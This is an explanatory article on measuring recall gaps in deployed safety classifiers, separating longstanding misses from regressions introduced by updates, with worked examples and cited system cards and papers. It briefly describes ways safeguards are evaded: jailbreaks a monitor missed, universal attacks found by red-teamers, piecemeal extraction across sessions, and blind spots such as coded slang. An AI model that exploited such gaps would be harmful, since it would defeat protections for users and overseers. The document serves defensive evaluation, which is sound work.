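# Known recall gaps in deployed safety classifiers: telling accepted limitations from regressions

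## What is a recall gap, and what does it mean to accept one?

A safety classifier is a model that scores content for harm. The content may be a message to a chatbot, the chatbot's answer, an uploaded image, or a step that an AI agent (a model that acts on a computer by itself) is about to take. If the score is above a set threshold, the classifier flags the content, and the surrounding system blocks it or sends it to a person for review. Companies rely on these classifiers because there is too much traffic for people to read.

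Every safety classifier misses some harmful cases. When developers test a new version, some of its misses are cases that the version already in use also fails to flag, and the rest come from the update. A team deciding whether to release the new version needs to know which is which. Separately, it needs to know which misses it can accept.

### Where the classifier sits

A classifier is seldom the only safeguard. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a fairly typical arrangement for keeping a web-browsing agent from helping anyone build a biological weapon. OpenAI trained the model to refuse and added two classifiers in sequence. The first is fast and flags anything to do with biology. The second, a slower reasoning model, checks what the first one flags and determines whether the user may see it. Automated systems and human reviewers also look through conversations for accounts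 to ban. In September 2026 OpenAI listed similar safeguards for its GPT-6 Astra model: training to refuse harmful cyber requests, extra protections against misuse, and monitoring that can stop activity.

How much a miss matters depends on how the layers connect. In some systems either of two layers can block, so a harmful case has to get past both. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports counts for one such system, an image generator. OpenAI produced 3,112 images from prompts designed to break its rules, and an automated grader judged 685 to be violations. A check on the finished image caught 598 of these, and a check on the prompt caught 529. Together they caught 658 and missed 27. The prompt check caught 60 of the 87 violations that got past the image check, or 69%, compared with 77% of all 685. Cases that are hard for one layer therefore seem to be somewhat harder for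 the other, and multiplying the two miss rates as though they were independent would give an estimate of about 20 misses instead of 27.

When classifiers run in sequence, by contrast, the pair can catch only what the first one passes on. If a fast classifier mistakes a message about a pathogen for something else, the message never reaches the reasoning model. Developers accept this limit to save time and computing power. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open models that judge content against a written policy, explains that such models can take too much time and computing power to run on everything, so OpenAI uses smaller classifiers internally to choose what its own reasoning classifier checks.

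### Counting misses

For example, a company might test the classifier it now uses, the released version, on 1,000 harmful messages and 9,000 harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages | 900 | 100 (misses) | 1,000 |
| Harmless messages | 300 (false alarms) | 8,700 | 9,000 |

Suppose a classifier reviews 1,000 harmful cases and flags 900 of them, along with 300 harmless ones. Its recall, the share of harmful cases that it flags, is 90%. The 100 harmful cases it fails to flag are called misses, or false negatives. Its precision, the share of flagged cases that are harmful, is 900 of 1,200, or 75%.

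Precision depends heavily on what share of messages are harmful. In this test the share is one in ten, but in real traffic it is usually much lower. If it were one in a thousand, the same classifier would flag 900 harmful messages and about 33,300 harmless ones in every million, and its precision would drop below 3%.

The company has also trained a new version, the candidate. It catches 905 of the 1,000 harmful messages and raises the same number of false alarms as the old one, which looks like a small gain. But 150 of the harmful messages use coded slang, words that sound innocent to outsiders, and the two versions do equally badly on that slice (a named part of the test cases).

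| Harmful messages | Number | Released version catches | Candidate catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| In coded slang | 150 | 90 (60%) | 90 (60%) |
| All others | 850 | 810 (95.3%) | 815 (95.9%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 900 (90%) | 905 (90.5%) |

A recall gap is a slice, such as the slang one, where recall is well below its level elsewhere. The slang slice contains 60 of the candidate's 95 misses. Two versions that each catch 90 messages may catch different ones, and only a case-by-case comparison can show whether they do.

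### The threshold

A team can usually raise recall by lowering the classifier's threshold, but the classifier then flags more harmless messages too. For the fast biology classifier in ChatGPT agent, OpenAI set a minimum recall of 0.95 and accepted the resulting precision. The classifier reached a recall of 0.960 and a precision of 0.737, so about a quarter of the conversations it flagged had nothing to do with biology. These false positives do little harm when a second classifier filters them out. The second classifier, a reasoning model, scored lower, with a recall of 0.838 and a precision of 0.647, on a test that OpenAI had deliberately made hard. Some of the test cases were jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into bypassing its safeguards) that an earlier version of the same monitor had missed.

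False alarms matter more when a flag means an outright refusal. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) argues for a tight limit on them because a classifier that wrongly flags a tenth of harmless queries would spoil the service for millions of people. Deployed systems therefore often have to keep that rate below 1%. At a rate of 1%, one safety classifier in the paper's experiments had a recall of only 40.0%. By contrast, Salinas-Medina and Liu (2026), in *RAG-Safe*, call missed harm the dominant risk in safety-critical moderation. The disagreement is mostly about how serious each kind of mistake is, which varies from one product to the next.

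Some systems have low rates of both false blocks and false allows. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) reports that a filter in front of AI agents had a false-block rate below 1% and a false-allow rate below 2% in production. These are the developers' own figures, and the filter has the fairly narrow job of handling direct attacks by users and requests outside the agent's purpose.

A recall figure therefore means little without the corresponding false-alarm rate, and some of the misses in any deployed classifier result from where somebody set the threshold.

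### Cause and risk

People easily confuse whether a miss existed before a change with whether the company can tolerate it, but an old miss can do as much harm as a new one. The team answers the first question, about cause, by comparing the versions from before and after the change. The second is about risk, and the answer depends on how much harm the missed message can do, how often such messages turn up, what the other layers catch and what a fix would take.

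A regression is a loss of performance caused by a change to the classifier. A known gap is a slice with low recall that the team measured and wrote down before the change. It becomes an accepted limitation only when a named person has judged it tolerable, for stated reasons and under stated conditions, so shipping the product with the gap does not by itself count as accepting it.

Recall alone does not settle the question of risk either. ChatGPT Images 2.0 has a thinking mode, in which the model reasons before it draws. In that mode the two checks together caught 406 of 464 violating images, a recall of 87.5%, against 96.1% in the ordinary mode. Anyone who looked only at recall would call thinking mode worse. But in thinking mode the model turned many of the bad requests into harmless pictures, so only 6.7% of its images broke the rules, against 22.0%. By OpenAI's count, 99.2% of all images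 in thinking mode either broke no rule or ran into a check, against 99.1% in the ordinary mode. (All these prompts were adversarial, so the figures are not rates for ordinary users.)

Some old gaps can be repaired, which affects whether a team should accept them. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) tested classifiers on a policy clause that their training had not covered. Two of them had recall about twelve points lower on that clause than on familiar ones, and no update had caused the gap. A correction step on top of the classifiers brought recall to within 1.8 points of its usual level on one dataset but closed only part of the gap on another. Microsoft advises customers to use cruder remedies, such as adjusting the severity threshold or adding a blocklist, when harmful content gets past its Azure AI Content Safety service, and to document and report whatever still gets through.

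### The four combinations

Whether the misses in the slang slice are tolerable depends on what the slang is used for. If teenagers use it to talk about vaping, the company may well decide that it can tolerate 60 misses in 150, particularly if moderators look at reported accounts anyway. The same 60 misses are intolerable if people use the slang to trade images of child abuse, even if the gap has existed for just as long.

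Developers sometimes leave old misses unfixed. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) compares two new image models with the one already released. For each of the three models, 0.36% of the test prompts in the hate category led to a violating image that would have reached the user, though equal rates do not prove that the same prompts got through. The card does not argue that 0.36% is tolerable, so OpenAI shipped this gap without, strictly speaking, accepting it.

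The ChatGPT agent card comes closer to true acceptance, because OpenAI lists several remaining risks in it and gives a reason for tolerating each. One is that a user might collect dangerous knowledge in small, innocent-looking pieces over many sessions. Any version of a classifier that checks conversations turn by turn has this weakness. OpenAI judged the risk low because novices gained little from the agent in a test. They averaged 50.5% with the agent and 44.7% without it on one quiz, and 36.9% with it and 37.8% without it on the other. This reason is open to challenge because each quiz lasted 60 minutes, while OpenAI's threat model assumes an attacker who probes for weeks or months. The study also had the statistical power to detect only a large effect. Still, OpenAI published its reason, so outsiders can dispute it, which is much of the purpose of writing it down.

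Other old gaps are much harder to defend. Tech Policy Press has described child-safety classifiers that infer abuse from two separate signals, nudity and apparent age. Since they were first deployed, such tools have been liable to miss abuse images that do not show the child's face or contain explicit nudity. It is hard to see how a platform could accept that gap without another layer to catch those images. Yet platforms typically cannot find out which method a vendor uses. *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports that published evaluations of these classifiers have been rare. The model card it discusses, which OpenAI (2026) published in November for its own classifier, has a section on known limitations.

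Sometimes the developer does fix old weaknesses. The UK government's AI Security Institute began testing OpenAI's biological safeguards on an earlier model with an earlier set of protections. Over four rounds, it found seven universal attacks, each a single method that defeats the safeguards across many requests. All seven also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent, and OpenAI patched them.

The clearest public case of a regression that a developer judged tolerable involves a chat model's own answers rather than a classifier. In March 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant although it did worse than its predecessor on some safety tests. OpenAI's scores, where higher is better, fell from 0.926 to 0.866 for sexual content and from 0.923 to 0.895 for self-harm, while the score for nonviolent wrongdoing rose from 0.832 to 0.921. OpenAI called the two falls regressions but said that online trials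 had shown no increase in undesirable answers about self-harm, that ChatGPT has further safeguards against sexual content, and that it would continue monitoring after launch. OpenAI had also disclosed that GPT-5.1 Thinking regressed on self-harm prompts that include images. It said it was working on improvements, so it is unclear whether it found that loss tolerable or just not worth a delay.

Public examples of a regression bad enough to stop a classifier's release are rare, perhaps because the rejected version never leaves the company. *Reasoning's Razor* reports an experiment that illustrates what one could look like. Letting models reason before they answered improved their overall accuracy, but at a false-alarm rate of 1%, the safety classifier's recall fell from 40.0% to 13.8%. A team that turned on reasoning as an upgrade would lose nearly two thirds of its detections at that rate,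 and could not tell from the accuracy figure.

### What a wrong label costs

Suppose a tester runs only the candidate, sees 60 misses among the 150 slang messages, mistakes them for a regression and blocks the candidate's release. This makes users no safer, because the version already in service has the same weakness in slang and catches five fewer messages elsewhere.

Holding back a new classifier because of its recall gaps can do more harm when its improvement is in something other than recall. Kumari's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* reports that, in OpenAI's early internal tests, its new classifier for child abuse images found roughly as many abusive images as the existing system and cut the number that people had to review by 48%. El Observador's *OpenAI lanza una herramienta gratuita para detectar material de abuso infantil* reports that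 reviewers confirmed 72% of alerts on production images as abuse. A tester who looked only at the abusive images that the new classifier missed would probably have found about as many as before. If OpenAI had held the classifier back because of those misses, its reviewers would have kept looking at almost twice as many images to find roughly the same number of abusive ones.

Suppose a worse candidate also catches 905 messages in all, but only 75 of the 150 in slang. Its total is still higher than the released version's. Someone on the team remembers, correctly, that the classifier has always been weak on slang, and approves the release. At least fifteen harmful messages that the previous version would have caught now get past. The team will compare the next candidate with this version, so those fifteen will look like old misses too.

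## How can a team tell an old miss from a new one?

A team avoids both of these mistakes by running the released version and the candidate on the same messages and comparing the results message by message. Totals are not enough, because they don't show which messages each version missed. In the running example, where the released version catches 900 messages and the candidate catches 905, the candidate could have anywhere from 0 to 95 new misses. It has none if it catches everything the released version catches plus five more, and 95 if the released version caught every message that the candidate misses.

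### The four-cell comparison

Before the update, the team has to save the released version so that it can be run again. Along with the model's weights, the team has to save the threshold, any policy text that the model reads, the code that prepares messages for scoring and any earlier classifier that chooses what this one sees, because they all affect which messages get flagged. If one of these is missing, the team is testing something other than the version in service.

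The team then runs both versions on the same cases, each at the threshold it uses, or would use, in deployment, and scores them against the same labels (the decisions about which cases are harmful). The cases should cover every slice that matters, and choosing them well is a separate problem.

Every harmful case now falls into one of four cells, which Benkert, Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2024) call "both correct", "both wrong", "positive flip" and "negative flip" in *Targeting Negative Flips in Active Learning using Validation Sets*. For a safety classifier, a harmful message that both versions miss ("both wrong") is a persistent miss. One that only the released version catches ("negative flip") is a new miss, and one that only the candidate catches ("positive flip") is a repaired miss.

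Here is the running example sorted this way, with a new second slice of 100 messages about self-harm that don't use the coded slang.

| Harmful messages | Number | Both catch | Both miss | Only released version catches | Only candidate catches | Recall, released version | Recall, candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In coded slang | 150 | 90 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 60% | 60% |
| About self-harm | 100 | 80 | 2 | 16 | 2 | 96% | 82% |
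| All others | 750 | 710 | 13 | 4 | 23 | 95.2% | 97.7% |
| Total | 1,000 | 880 | 75 | 20 | 25 | 90% | 90.5% |

Of the candidate's 95 misses, 75 are persistent and 20 are new. The two versions agree on every slang message, so the update did not cause the 60 misses there. The self-harm slice contains 16 of the 20 new misses, and its recall falls from 0.96 to 0.82. Total recall still rises because the candidate fixes 23 misses among the other messages. Splitting the test only into slang and everything else would have hidden the self-harm regression, since recall outside the slang slice rises slightly.

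The same sorting works for harmless messages. Each version raises 300 false alarms, but not necessarily on the same messages, and users will notice when the candidate starts blocking their ordinary messages.

Someone should also read the messages in the cells. If a harmless message is mislabeled "harmful" and both versions rightly let it through, it counts as a persistent miss and makes an old gap look bigger than it is.

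### Negative flips

Researchers call a case that the old model gets right and the new one gets wrong a negative flip. The negative flip rate (NFR) is the share of such cases in the whole test:

NFR = (cases that the old model gets right and the new one gets wrong) ÷ (all cases)

For a safety classifier this figure mixes two kinds of mistake, because a harmless message that only the new version flags is also a negative flip. The 20 new misses would make up just 0.2% of the 10,000 messages in the full test. It is more useful to restrict the rate to harmful cases:

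NFR on harmful cases = new misses ÷ harmful cases = 20 ÷ 1,000 = 2%

In the self-harm slice, the rate of new misses is 16 ÷ 100, or 16%. The change in recall equals the share of repaired misses minus the share of new ones. The candidate's recall is therefore 0.900 + 0.025 − 0.020 = 0.905 over all harmful messages and 0.96 + 0.02 − 0.16 = 0.82 in the self-harm slice. Recall can change only slightly even when many old misses are repaired and many new ones appear.

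Papers use different denominators for this rate. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) counts only the cases that the old model got right, which would turn 2% into 20 ÷ 900, or 2.2%. The two rates differ more when the old model is less accurate. In the slang slice, where the released version catches only 60%, a candidate that lost 15 messages would have a rate of 10% if the team divided by all the messages in the slice, and 16.7% if it divided by those the released version caught.

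The measure comes from *Positive-Congruent Training* by Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), who studied image classifiers at Amazon. They compared two copies of ResNet-152, a standard image-recognition network, that differed only in the random values from which training started. Both copies were right on 78.3% of the test images, but their results differed on 10.4% of them. If the differences split evenly, replacing one copy with the other would introduce errors on 5.2% of images without improving accuracy. Replacing AlexNet, a much older network, with ResNet-152 cut the error rate sharply, but about 3% of images still went from right to wrong.

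A model with few errors cannot have many negative flips, so Yan and colleagues also report a relative rate. They divide the NFR by the rate expected if the two models' errors were unrelated, which is the old model's accuracy times the new model's error rate. For the harmful messages in the running example, the expected rate is 0.90 × 0.095, or about 86 new misses in 1,000. The candidate has 20, or 23% of that number, so the two versions mostly miss the same messages.

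Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, repeated the exercise on text, which is closer to the input of most safety classifiers. Their old model was BERT-base, then a widely used language model, which they trained for tasks such as recognising paraphrases. They replaced it with five alternatives, one of them the same model trained from another random seed, and averaged the results over five seeds. In their main comparison, the negative flip rate (the share of cases that went from right to wrong) was always at least 1.98%, while they reported an average accuracy gain of 1.4%. On a task of spotting duplicate questions, a larger version of BERT raised accuracy by 0.35 points but got 2.82% of cases wrong that the old model had got right. Changing only the seed produced a negative flip rate of 4.17% in one paraphrase task, although that test had only about 400 cases.

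Some of a candidate's new misses may come from retraining itself rather than from anything the developers meant to change. A team can check this by retraining the released version on its original data with a different seed and counting how many previously caught examples it now misses. If the self-harm losses appear there too, searching the new training data for their cause is probably a waste of time. The losses still count as a regression, because users lose those detections either way.

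Negative flips don't always become rarer as models improve. Benkert and colleagues added labelled training images in rounds and measured accuracy and the flip rate. Accuracy kept rising, but the flip rate fell on a set of images with 10 categories and rose on one with 100. In further tests, it also rose when some categories had far fewer training examples than others. Safety classifiers are normally trained on data with this kind of imbalance, and the rarest harms may have very few examples.

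None of these studies used a deployed safety classifier, so their percentages are a poor guide to how many new misses a content filter will have. In *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) apply the idea to security, where a negative flip can be malware that a detector caught before an update and lets through afterwards. They also point out that an update can leave a classifier's answer to the original input unchanged and still make it possible to fool the classifier by altering that input slightly. To find such losses, a tester has to search for new attacks against each version, because replaying the attacks that failed against the old version could miss some that work against the new one.

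### Reducing new misses, and what it costs

A team that finds 16 new misses about self-harm will want to fix them and keep the 25 repairs. The simplest way to avoid negative flips is to copy the old model, as Yan and colleagues note, but then nothing improves. Their own method, focal distillation, adds a penalty during training when the new model's output differs from the old one's, with extra weight on cases that the old model got right. When the same small network was trained twice, the method cut the negative flip rate from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the new model's error rate rose from 30.29% to 30.47%. Averaging the outputs of many networks lowered the flip rate further, to 1.70%, but the combined model had about sixteen times as many parameters, which is hard to justify for a filter that runs on every message.

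The gains were smaller and less consistent on text. Xie and colleagues found that distillation cut negative flips by an average of about 31% when the new model was another BERT-base and 36% when it was the larger BERT. An ensemble of five models cut them by 56% and 21%, respectively. With BERT-base, distillation slightly increased negative flips on two of the seven tasks.

*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2026) improves on these results for models that have to learn new categories, as a safety classifier must when a company adds a kind of harm to its policy. The researchers trained an old model on half of the categories in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and a new one on all of them. With ordinary training, the negative flip rate was 9.15%. Their method biases training so that the new categories do not crowd out the old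 ones, and it reduced the rate to 6.09% at almost the same overall error (32.76%, against 32.88%). It also requires an additional reference model, trained on all the categories, and a setting that the developer has to tune for each dataset. A variant reduced the rate to 6.02%, but overall error rose to 34.12%.

Any method that pulls a new safety classifier towards the old one can make the old one's mistakes harder to fix. Ordinary distillation, for example, copies the old model's mistakes along with its successes, so it can prevent repairs. Focal distillation lessens this risk, but some risk remains if the developer also gives some weight to the cases the old model got wrong. A team could end up with fewer new misses but a slang gap that is harder to close.

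Another option is to keep the old model running alongside the new one. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes research on choosing between the old and new predictions, or combining them, case by case. In the running example, suppose the company flags a message whenever either version does. It would then catch 925 of the 1,000 harmful messages and have no new misses, because every message the old version flags would still be flagged. But it would have to pay to run two models on all traffic, and it would raise between 300 and 600 false alarms, depending on how far the two sets overlap. With 600 false alarms, precision would drop from 75% to 61%.

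A team could save money by consulting the old model only where the new one seems likely to be wrong. Sheng and Lu tested whether model outputs can be used to predict these errors. Using six updates of openly available language models, they tried signals such as the new model's confidence and the distance between the two models' outputs. No signal worked best across all tasks and updates. They then sent the riskiest 10% of cases back to the old model and showed the results for three combinations of update and task. Only one had a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points on a set of at most 164 programming problems, or about three problems. The old model was also wrong on many of the cases sent back to it, and each time it replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, that cancelled out a repair.

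Some teams cannot retrain their classifier. *RAGFlip* (2026) studies companies that replace the search component of an AI system with one that someone else trained independently. It mentions weight interpolation, which blends the parameters of the old and new models, as a published remedy for negative flips, but this does not help a buyer who receives only a finished replacement. A platform that licenses its classifier from a vendor is in much the same position, and can only count the new misses and complain about them.

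A less demanding approach is to retrain on all the data each time and limit how far scores can fall. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail, or safety classifier around a language model, that the security company Sangfor updates whenever a new threat gets past it. Each version starts from the same base model and learns from the data kept for all earlier threats. It can ship only if its F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall, falls by no more than 5 points on any earlier threat. The score on the first added threat stayed between 95 and 97 over the next five updates. However, F1 can stay steady when newly corrected errors offset new misses, so the rule limits net losses rather than new misses.

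### Old misses that nobody had tested for

Testers often discover a gap while testing a candidate, because that is when they write new test cases. The released version may have the same gap, so they need to run it on the new cases too before they blame the candidate.

After the original version of Sangfor's guardrail was in service, Ming and colleagues used production traffic to build a test set for one of the threats, misinformation about territorial sovereignty. The original version scored 21.56 out of 100 on this set, and the first update, which dealt with a different threat, scored 24.62. Without the original version's score, a team could mistake the update's low score for a regression, when the weakness had been there from the start but had not been measured. The second update, which had training data for this threat, scored 98.98.

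A gap like this existed before the update, so the update did not cause it. The team still cannot claim that anyone had accepted the gap, because it was not a known one.

"Old" also means only that the miss predates the candidate. To find out when misses like the fifteen lost slang messages in the earlier scenario began, the team has to run a version from before the release that caused them. This is one use of a fixed reference, which is an earlier version or a recall level that stays the same from one release to the next.

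### When something besides the model has changed

The four cells show which messages the company would stop catching if it replaced the released version with the candidate. They do not show why, and a release often changes several things at once.

Retraining tends to shift a classifier's scores, so the same numerical threshold can become stricter or looser. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (2026) uses only harmless samples to convert each release's raw scores to a common scale, so that a given threshold keeps the same target false-alarm rate across releases. In the running example, the comparison is fair because both versions raise equally many false alarms. If the candidate had a stricter threshold, the team could rerun the released model with its threshold adjusted to raise as many false alarms as the candidate. New misses that also appear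 in this run come from the stricter threshold, and the rest come from the new model. Users lose the detection in both cases, but the team can undo a threshold change much more easily than a change in the model.

**Changes to the policy or labels.** When a company widens its definition of harm, messages that the released version correctly let through now count as misses. If both versions miss them, the update did not cause the misses, but the released version did not fail under its own policy either. Old results also can't be compared with new ones if the people or models who judge harm change their criteria. *Enmo Safety* (2026), which describes a protective layer around language models, changed its rubric for judging answers partway through its experiments. Results from before and after the change were not comparable, so it judged every condition with the new rubric. A team that has changed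 its labels should likewise rejudge the released version's results by the new criteria before filling in the cells.

Recall can fall without any change to the classifier because the traffic has changed, for instance when people invent new slang. The team can check for this by running the released version on a saved sample of older messages and on a fresh one, with the same labelling rules for both. If recall holds up on the older messages but is lower on the fresh ones, the loss is real, but it comes from a change in the messages and not from an update to the classifier. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) applies a version of this test to detectors of AI-assisted writing. It freezes a detector trained on an early language model from one vendor and measures how much text from the vendor's later models the detector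 still catches.

A similar difference can exist from the first day if the test messages never resembled the real ones. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) set jailbreak detectors' thresholds to wrongly flag 5% of a curated set of harmless prompts. On prompts from real users, the false-alarm rate exceeded 5% in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model. A team that compared an old version's results on the curated test with a new version's live results could easily mistake this difference for an effect of the update.

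Some classifiers, called probes, take as input the internal activity of the language model processing a message, rather than the message's text. If the company replaces the language model, the probe's input changes completely even though its own files and threshold stay the same. In the largest case reported in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026), the share of harmless prompts that the probe flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. A standard measure of how well the probe ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones barely changed, so a team monitoring only that measure would not have noticed the problem. If scores shifted in the other direction, the same team would overlook new misses. The team therefore has to compare the released probe on the old language model with the same probe on the new one.

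When several of these components change in one release, the team can start from the released configuration and change one component at a time. This does not always isolate a single cause. A message may get through only when the new model and the new threshold are used together, in which case the combination caused the miss.

### When the answers vary between runs

Many recent safety classifiers are language models that write out a judgement, and they can judge the same message differently from one run to the next. If a team runs each version only once, some verdicts will differ for reasons unrelated to the update, and the team will miss some changes that the update did cause.

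Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, estimated how often this happens. He gave 2,000 multiple-choice questions to two successive versions of Meta's Llama model, ten times each, and counted a change as reliable only if it was larger than the variation between runs could explain. He compared the results with those from the usual practice of asking each version once, at a setting that always picks the most likely word. The single runs flagged 329 questions as changed, but 83 of these showed no reliable change over the repeated runs. Of the 425 questions with a reliable change, the single runs missed 179. Some of the disagreement may arise because the repeated runs allowed some randomness and the single runs did not. The questions also tested knowledge, not harm detection. Even so, a team that uses a language model as its classifier should not trust a table of four cells built from one run.

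A team can separate new misses from random variation by running each version several times on every message and recording how often it flags each one. A message that the released version flags nine times in ten and the candidate flags twice in ten is a new miss for practical purposes. A drop from six times to five is not evidence of a new miss. The team can also run the released version against itself. If two rounds with the same version produce 12 apparent new misses, then 20 between the released version and the candidate is much less alarming than it looks. Statistical tests can help the team decide how large a difference has to be before it counts.

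### When the old version can no longer be run

If a vendor has withdrawn the old model or the team has overwritten it, stored results are the next best option, provided they record the outcome for each message and the messages and labels have not changed since. Retraining the old version from its original data is a poor substitute, because in the experiments with random seeds, retrained models made mistakes on different cases.

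A team that has kept only the released version's totals can still work out limits on the number of new misses in a slice. The number is at least the fall in catches, and at most the candidate's total misses or the released version's total catches, whichever is smaller. In the self-harm slice, the released version caught 96 messages, and the candidate catches 82 and misses 18, so there are between 14 and 18 new misses. The old recall figure is therefore enough to show that the candidate misses some messages the released version caught. In the slang slice, both versions catch 90 messages and miss 60, so there could be anywhere from 0 to 60 new misses, and the unchanged recall figure is only weak evidence that the misses are the same ones.

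If a team has neither stored results nor totals for the same cases, it cannot tell whether a miss is old or new. Someone may remember that the classifier was always weak in that area, but the fifteen lost slang messages show that this is not enough to decide.

### Deciding where a miss came from

For any miss that a tester finds in the candidate, the team can go through these steps:

1. Check that the message is harmful under the current policy. If it is not, correct the label. If it is harmful only because the policy has changed, note that next to the result.
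2. Run the released version on the same message, with its own threshold and everything else it uses in service. If that is impossible, look up its stored result for the message. If there is none, the answer is "cannot be determined".
3. If either version's answers vary, repeat the runs. If the two versions' results overlap too much to separate them, the answer is again "cannot be determined".
4. If the released version also misses the message, it is a persistent miss and the candidate did not cause it. An earlier version, if one still runs, can show how far back it goes.
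5. If the released version catches the message, it is a new miss. Change the threshold, the model and the other components one at a time to find the cause.
6. Count new and repaired misses in each slice. If the new ones outnumber the repaired ones by more than chance would explain, and the change to the classifier accounts for the difference, the slice has a regression.

A miss whose origin the team cannot determine should keep that label, even if it seems likely to be an old one.

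## How is the size of a gap measured?

The comparison in the four cells requires a test in which every message is already labelled, but real traffic has no labels. To measure how much coded slang its classifier misses in deployment, a company has to look for messages that were never flagged or reported.

### Why misses are hard to find

Human reviewers mostly see messages the classifier has flagged. They can estimate precision by labeling a random sample of these messages and counting the harmful ones. To estimate recall, they also need the number of harmful messages the classifier missed, and those are scattered through traffic that nobody reviews.

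Suppose the company handles 1,000,000 messages, of which 1,000 are harmful. The classifier flags 10,000 messages, including 900 of the harmful ones. (Its false-alarm rate is lower here than in the earlier test, as it would be if the test's harmless messages were unusually tricky.) The 990,000 unflagged messages contain the 100 misses. If reviewers label a random 10,000 of these messages, they will find about one miss on average, and each miss they find represents 99 among the unflagged messages.

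| Misses found in the sample | Chance | Estimated misses in the traffic | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 37% | 99 | 90.1% |
| 2 | 19% | 198 | 82.0% |
| 3 or more | 8% | 297 or more | 75.2% or less |

The true recall is 90%, but the team has more than a one-in-three chance of concluding that its classifier is perfect. It also has about a one-in-four chance of overestimating the number of misses by a factor of roughly two or more. *On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks* (2020) reports almost the same probability, 26%, for a similar problem with rare false positives.

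The slang gap is even harder to measure. If slang accounts for 60 of the 100 misses, as it does in the test, there is a 54% chance that the sample contains no slang misses.

Labelling more messages improves the estimate, but slowly. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, calculate that estimating a rate of 1% to within a fifth of its true value, with 95% confidence, requires labelling 9,508 randomly sampled items. A rate of 0.1% requires 95,941. In the example, only 0.01% of unflagged messages are misses, so the same formula gives about 950,000. A team can use fewer labels if its classifier catches most harmful messages, because even a large error in the number of misses then has a limited effect on recall. If the team accepts an estimate anywhere from 50 to 150 misses, which puts recall between 86% and 95%, it needs about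 150,000 labels.

Some companies may prefer to report accuracy, the share of all items sorted correctly, because it is easier to score well on. The Digital Services Act, an EU law, requires online platforms to publish indicators of the "accuracy" of their automated moderation but doesn't define the word. Wei and colleagues built a crude filter from ten keywords and ran it on 1.7 million news comments, about 6% of them toxic. It sorted nearly 95% of all the comments correctly but caught only 33% of the toxic ones. The researchers argue that platforms should report precision and recall instead.

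Measuring what an update changes takes much less work. The team can run the candidate silently on the same live traffic as the released version. Every new miss is among the messages that only the released version flags, and every repaired miss is among those that only the candidate flags. If each version flags 10,000 messages, reviewers have at most 20,000 disagreements to label. Persistent misses are among the far more numerous messages that neither version flags, so a team may know exactly how many detections an update gained and lost but have only a rough idea of how large the old gap is.

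### Sampling by score

Reviewers will find more misses per hour among messages that score just below the threshold, since these are usually more likely to be misses than messages that score near zero. In stratified sampling, the team sorts unflagged messages into bins by score, labels a random sample from each bin, and multiplies the share of misses in each sample by the number of messages in that bin. Adding up the results gives the estimated total number of misses.

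Wei and colleagues tested this on comments their keyword filter had let through. The best settings needed about half as many labels as random sampling. They recommend using bins with equal numbers of messages and taking a small pilot sample from each to show where further labels would help most.

They then used the method to estimate what share of personal attacks six Reddit forums had removed. It needed 15% to 42% fewer labels than random sampling. The estimated recall was about 10% in a politics forum and 84% in one for legal advice. Both are upper limits, because the researchers could not see the removed comments and had to assume that every removal was correct. The figures also include removals by human moderators, so they describe the forums' moderation as a whole rather than a classifier.

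*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest applies the same idea continuously, with a system that has sampled the site's content every day for over a year. A post's chance of selection depends on how many views it received multiplied by a risk score from Pinterest's safety models. Samples drawn this way contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples weighted by views alone. To correct for the uneven selection, the system divides each post's contribution by the post's chance of selection.

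Pinterest measures prevalence, the share of views that go to violating content, and a team can count misses in the same way. The team weights each miss in its sample by the inverse of its chance of selection, so a missed message that had a one-in-four chance counts as four misses.

This correction makes the estimate right on average even when the scores are poor, but any single estimate can still be far off. Suppose 20,000 unflagged messages score just below the threshold and contain 40 of the misses. The other 970,000 score lower and contain the 60 coded-slang misses, which the classifier scored as harmless. The team labels 5,000 messages from each group. It finds about ten misses in the first group and correctly estimates that there are about 40. In the larger group, it has a 73% chance of finding none, which would put estimated overall recall at about 96%. If it finds one slang miss, that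 message counts as 194 misses, and estimated recall drops to 79%.

Purely random sampling had a 54% chance of finding no slang, so weighting by score made this gap harder to see. The classifier's score is a poor guide to harm that the classifier does not recognise. A related problem, raised in *Low-Shot Validation* (2021), is that the most efficient way to choose samples relies on well-calibrated scores, which neural networks often fail to give, particularly for rare categories.

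A team can reduce the problem by sorting messages with something other than the classifier under test, such as a separately trained model or a list of suspected slang terms. It should also avoid giving any score too much weight when selecting messages. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, multiplying views by the risk score narrowed the margin of error by about 46% compared with views alone. Raising the score to the fourth power made the margin 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score, because a few unlikely selections then dominated the result.

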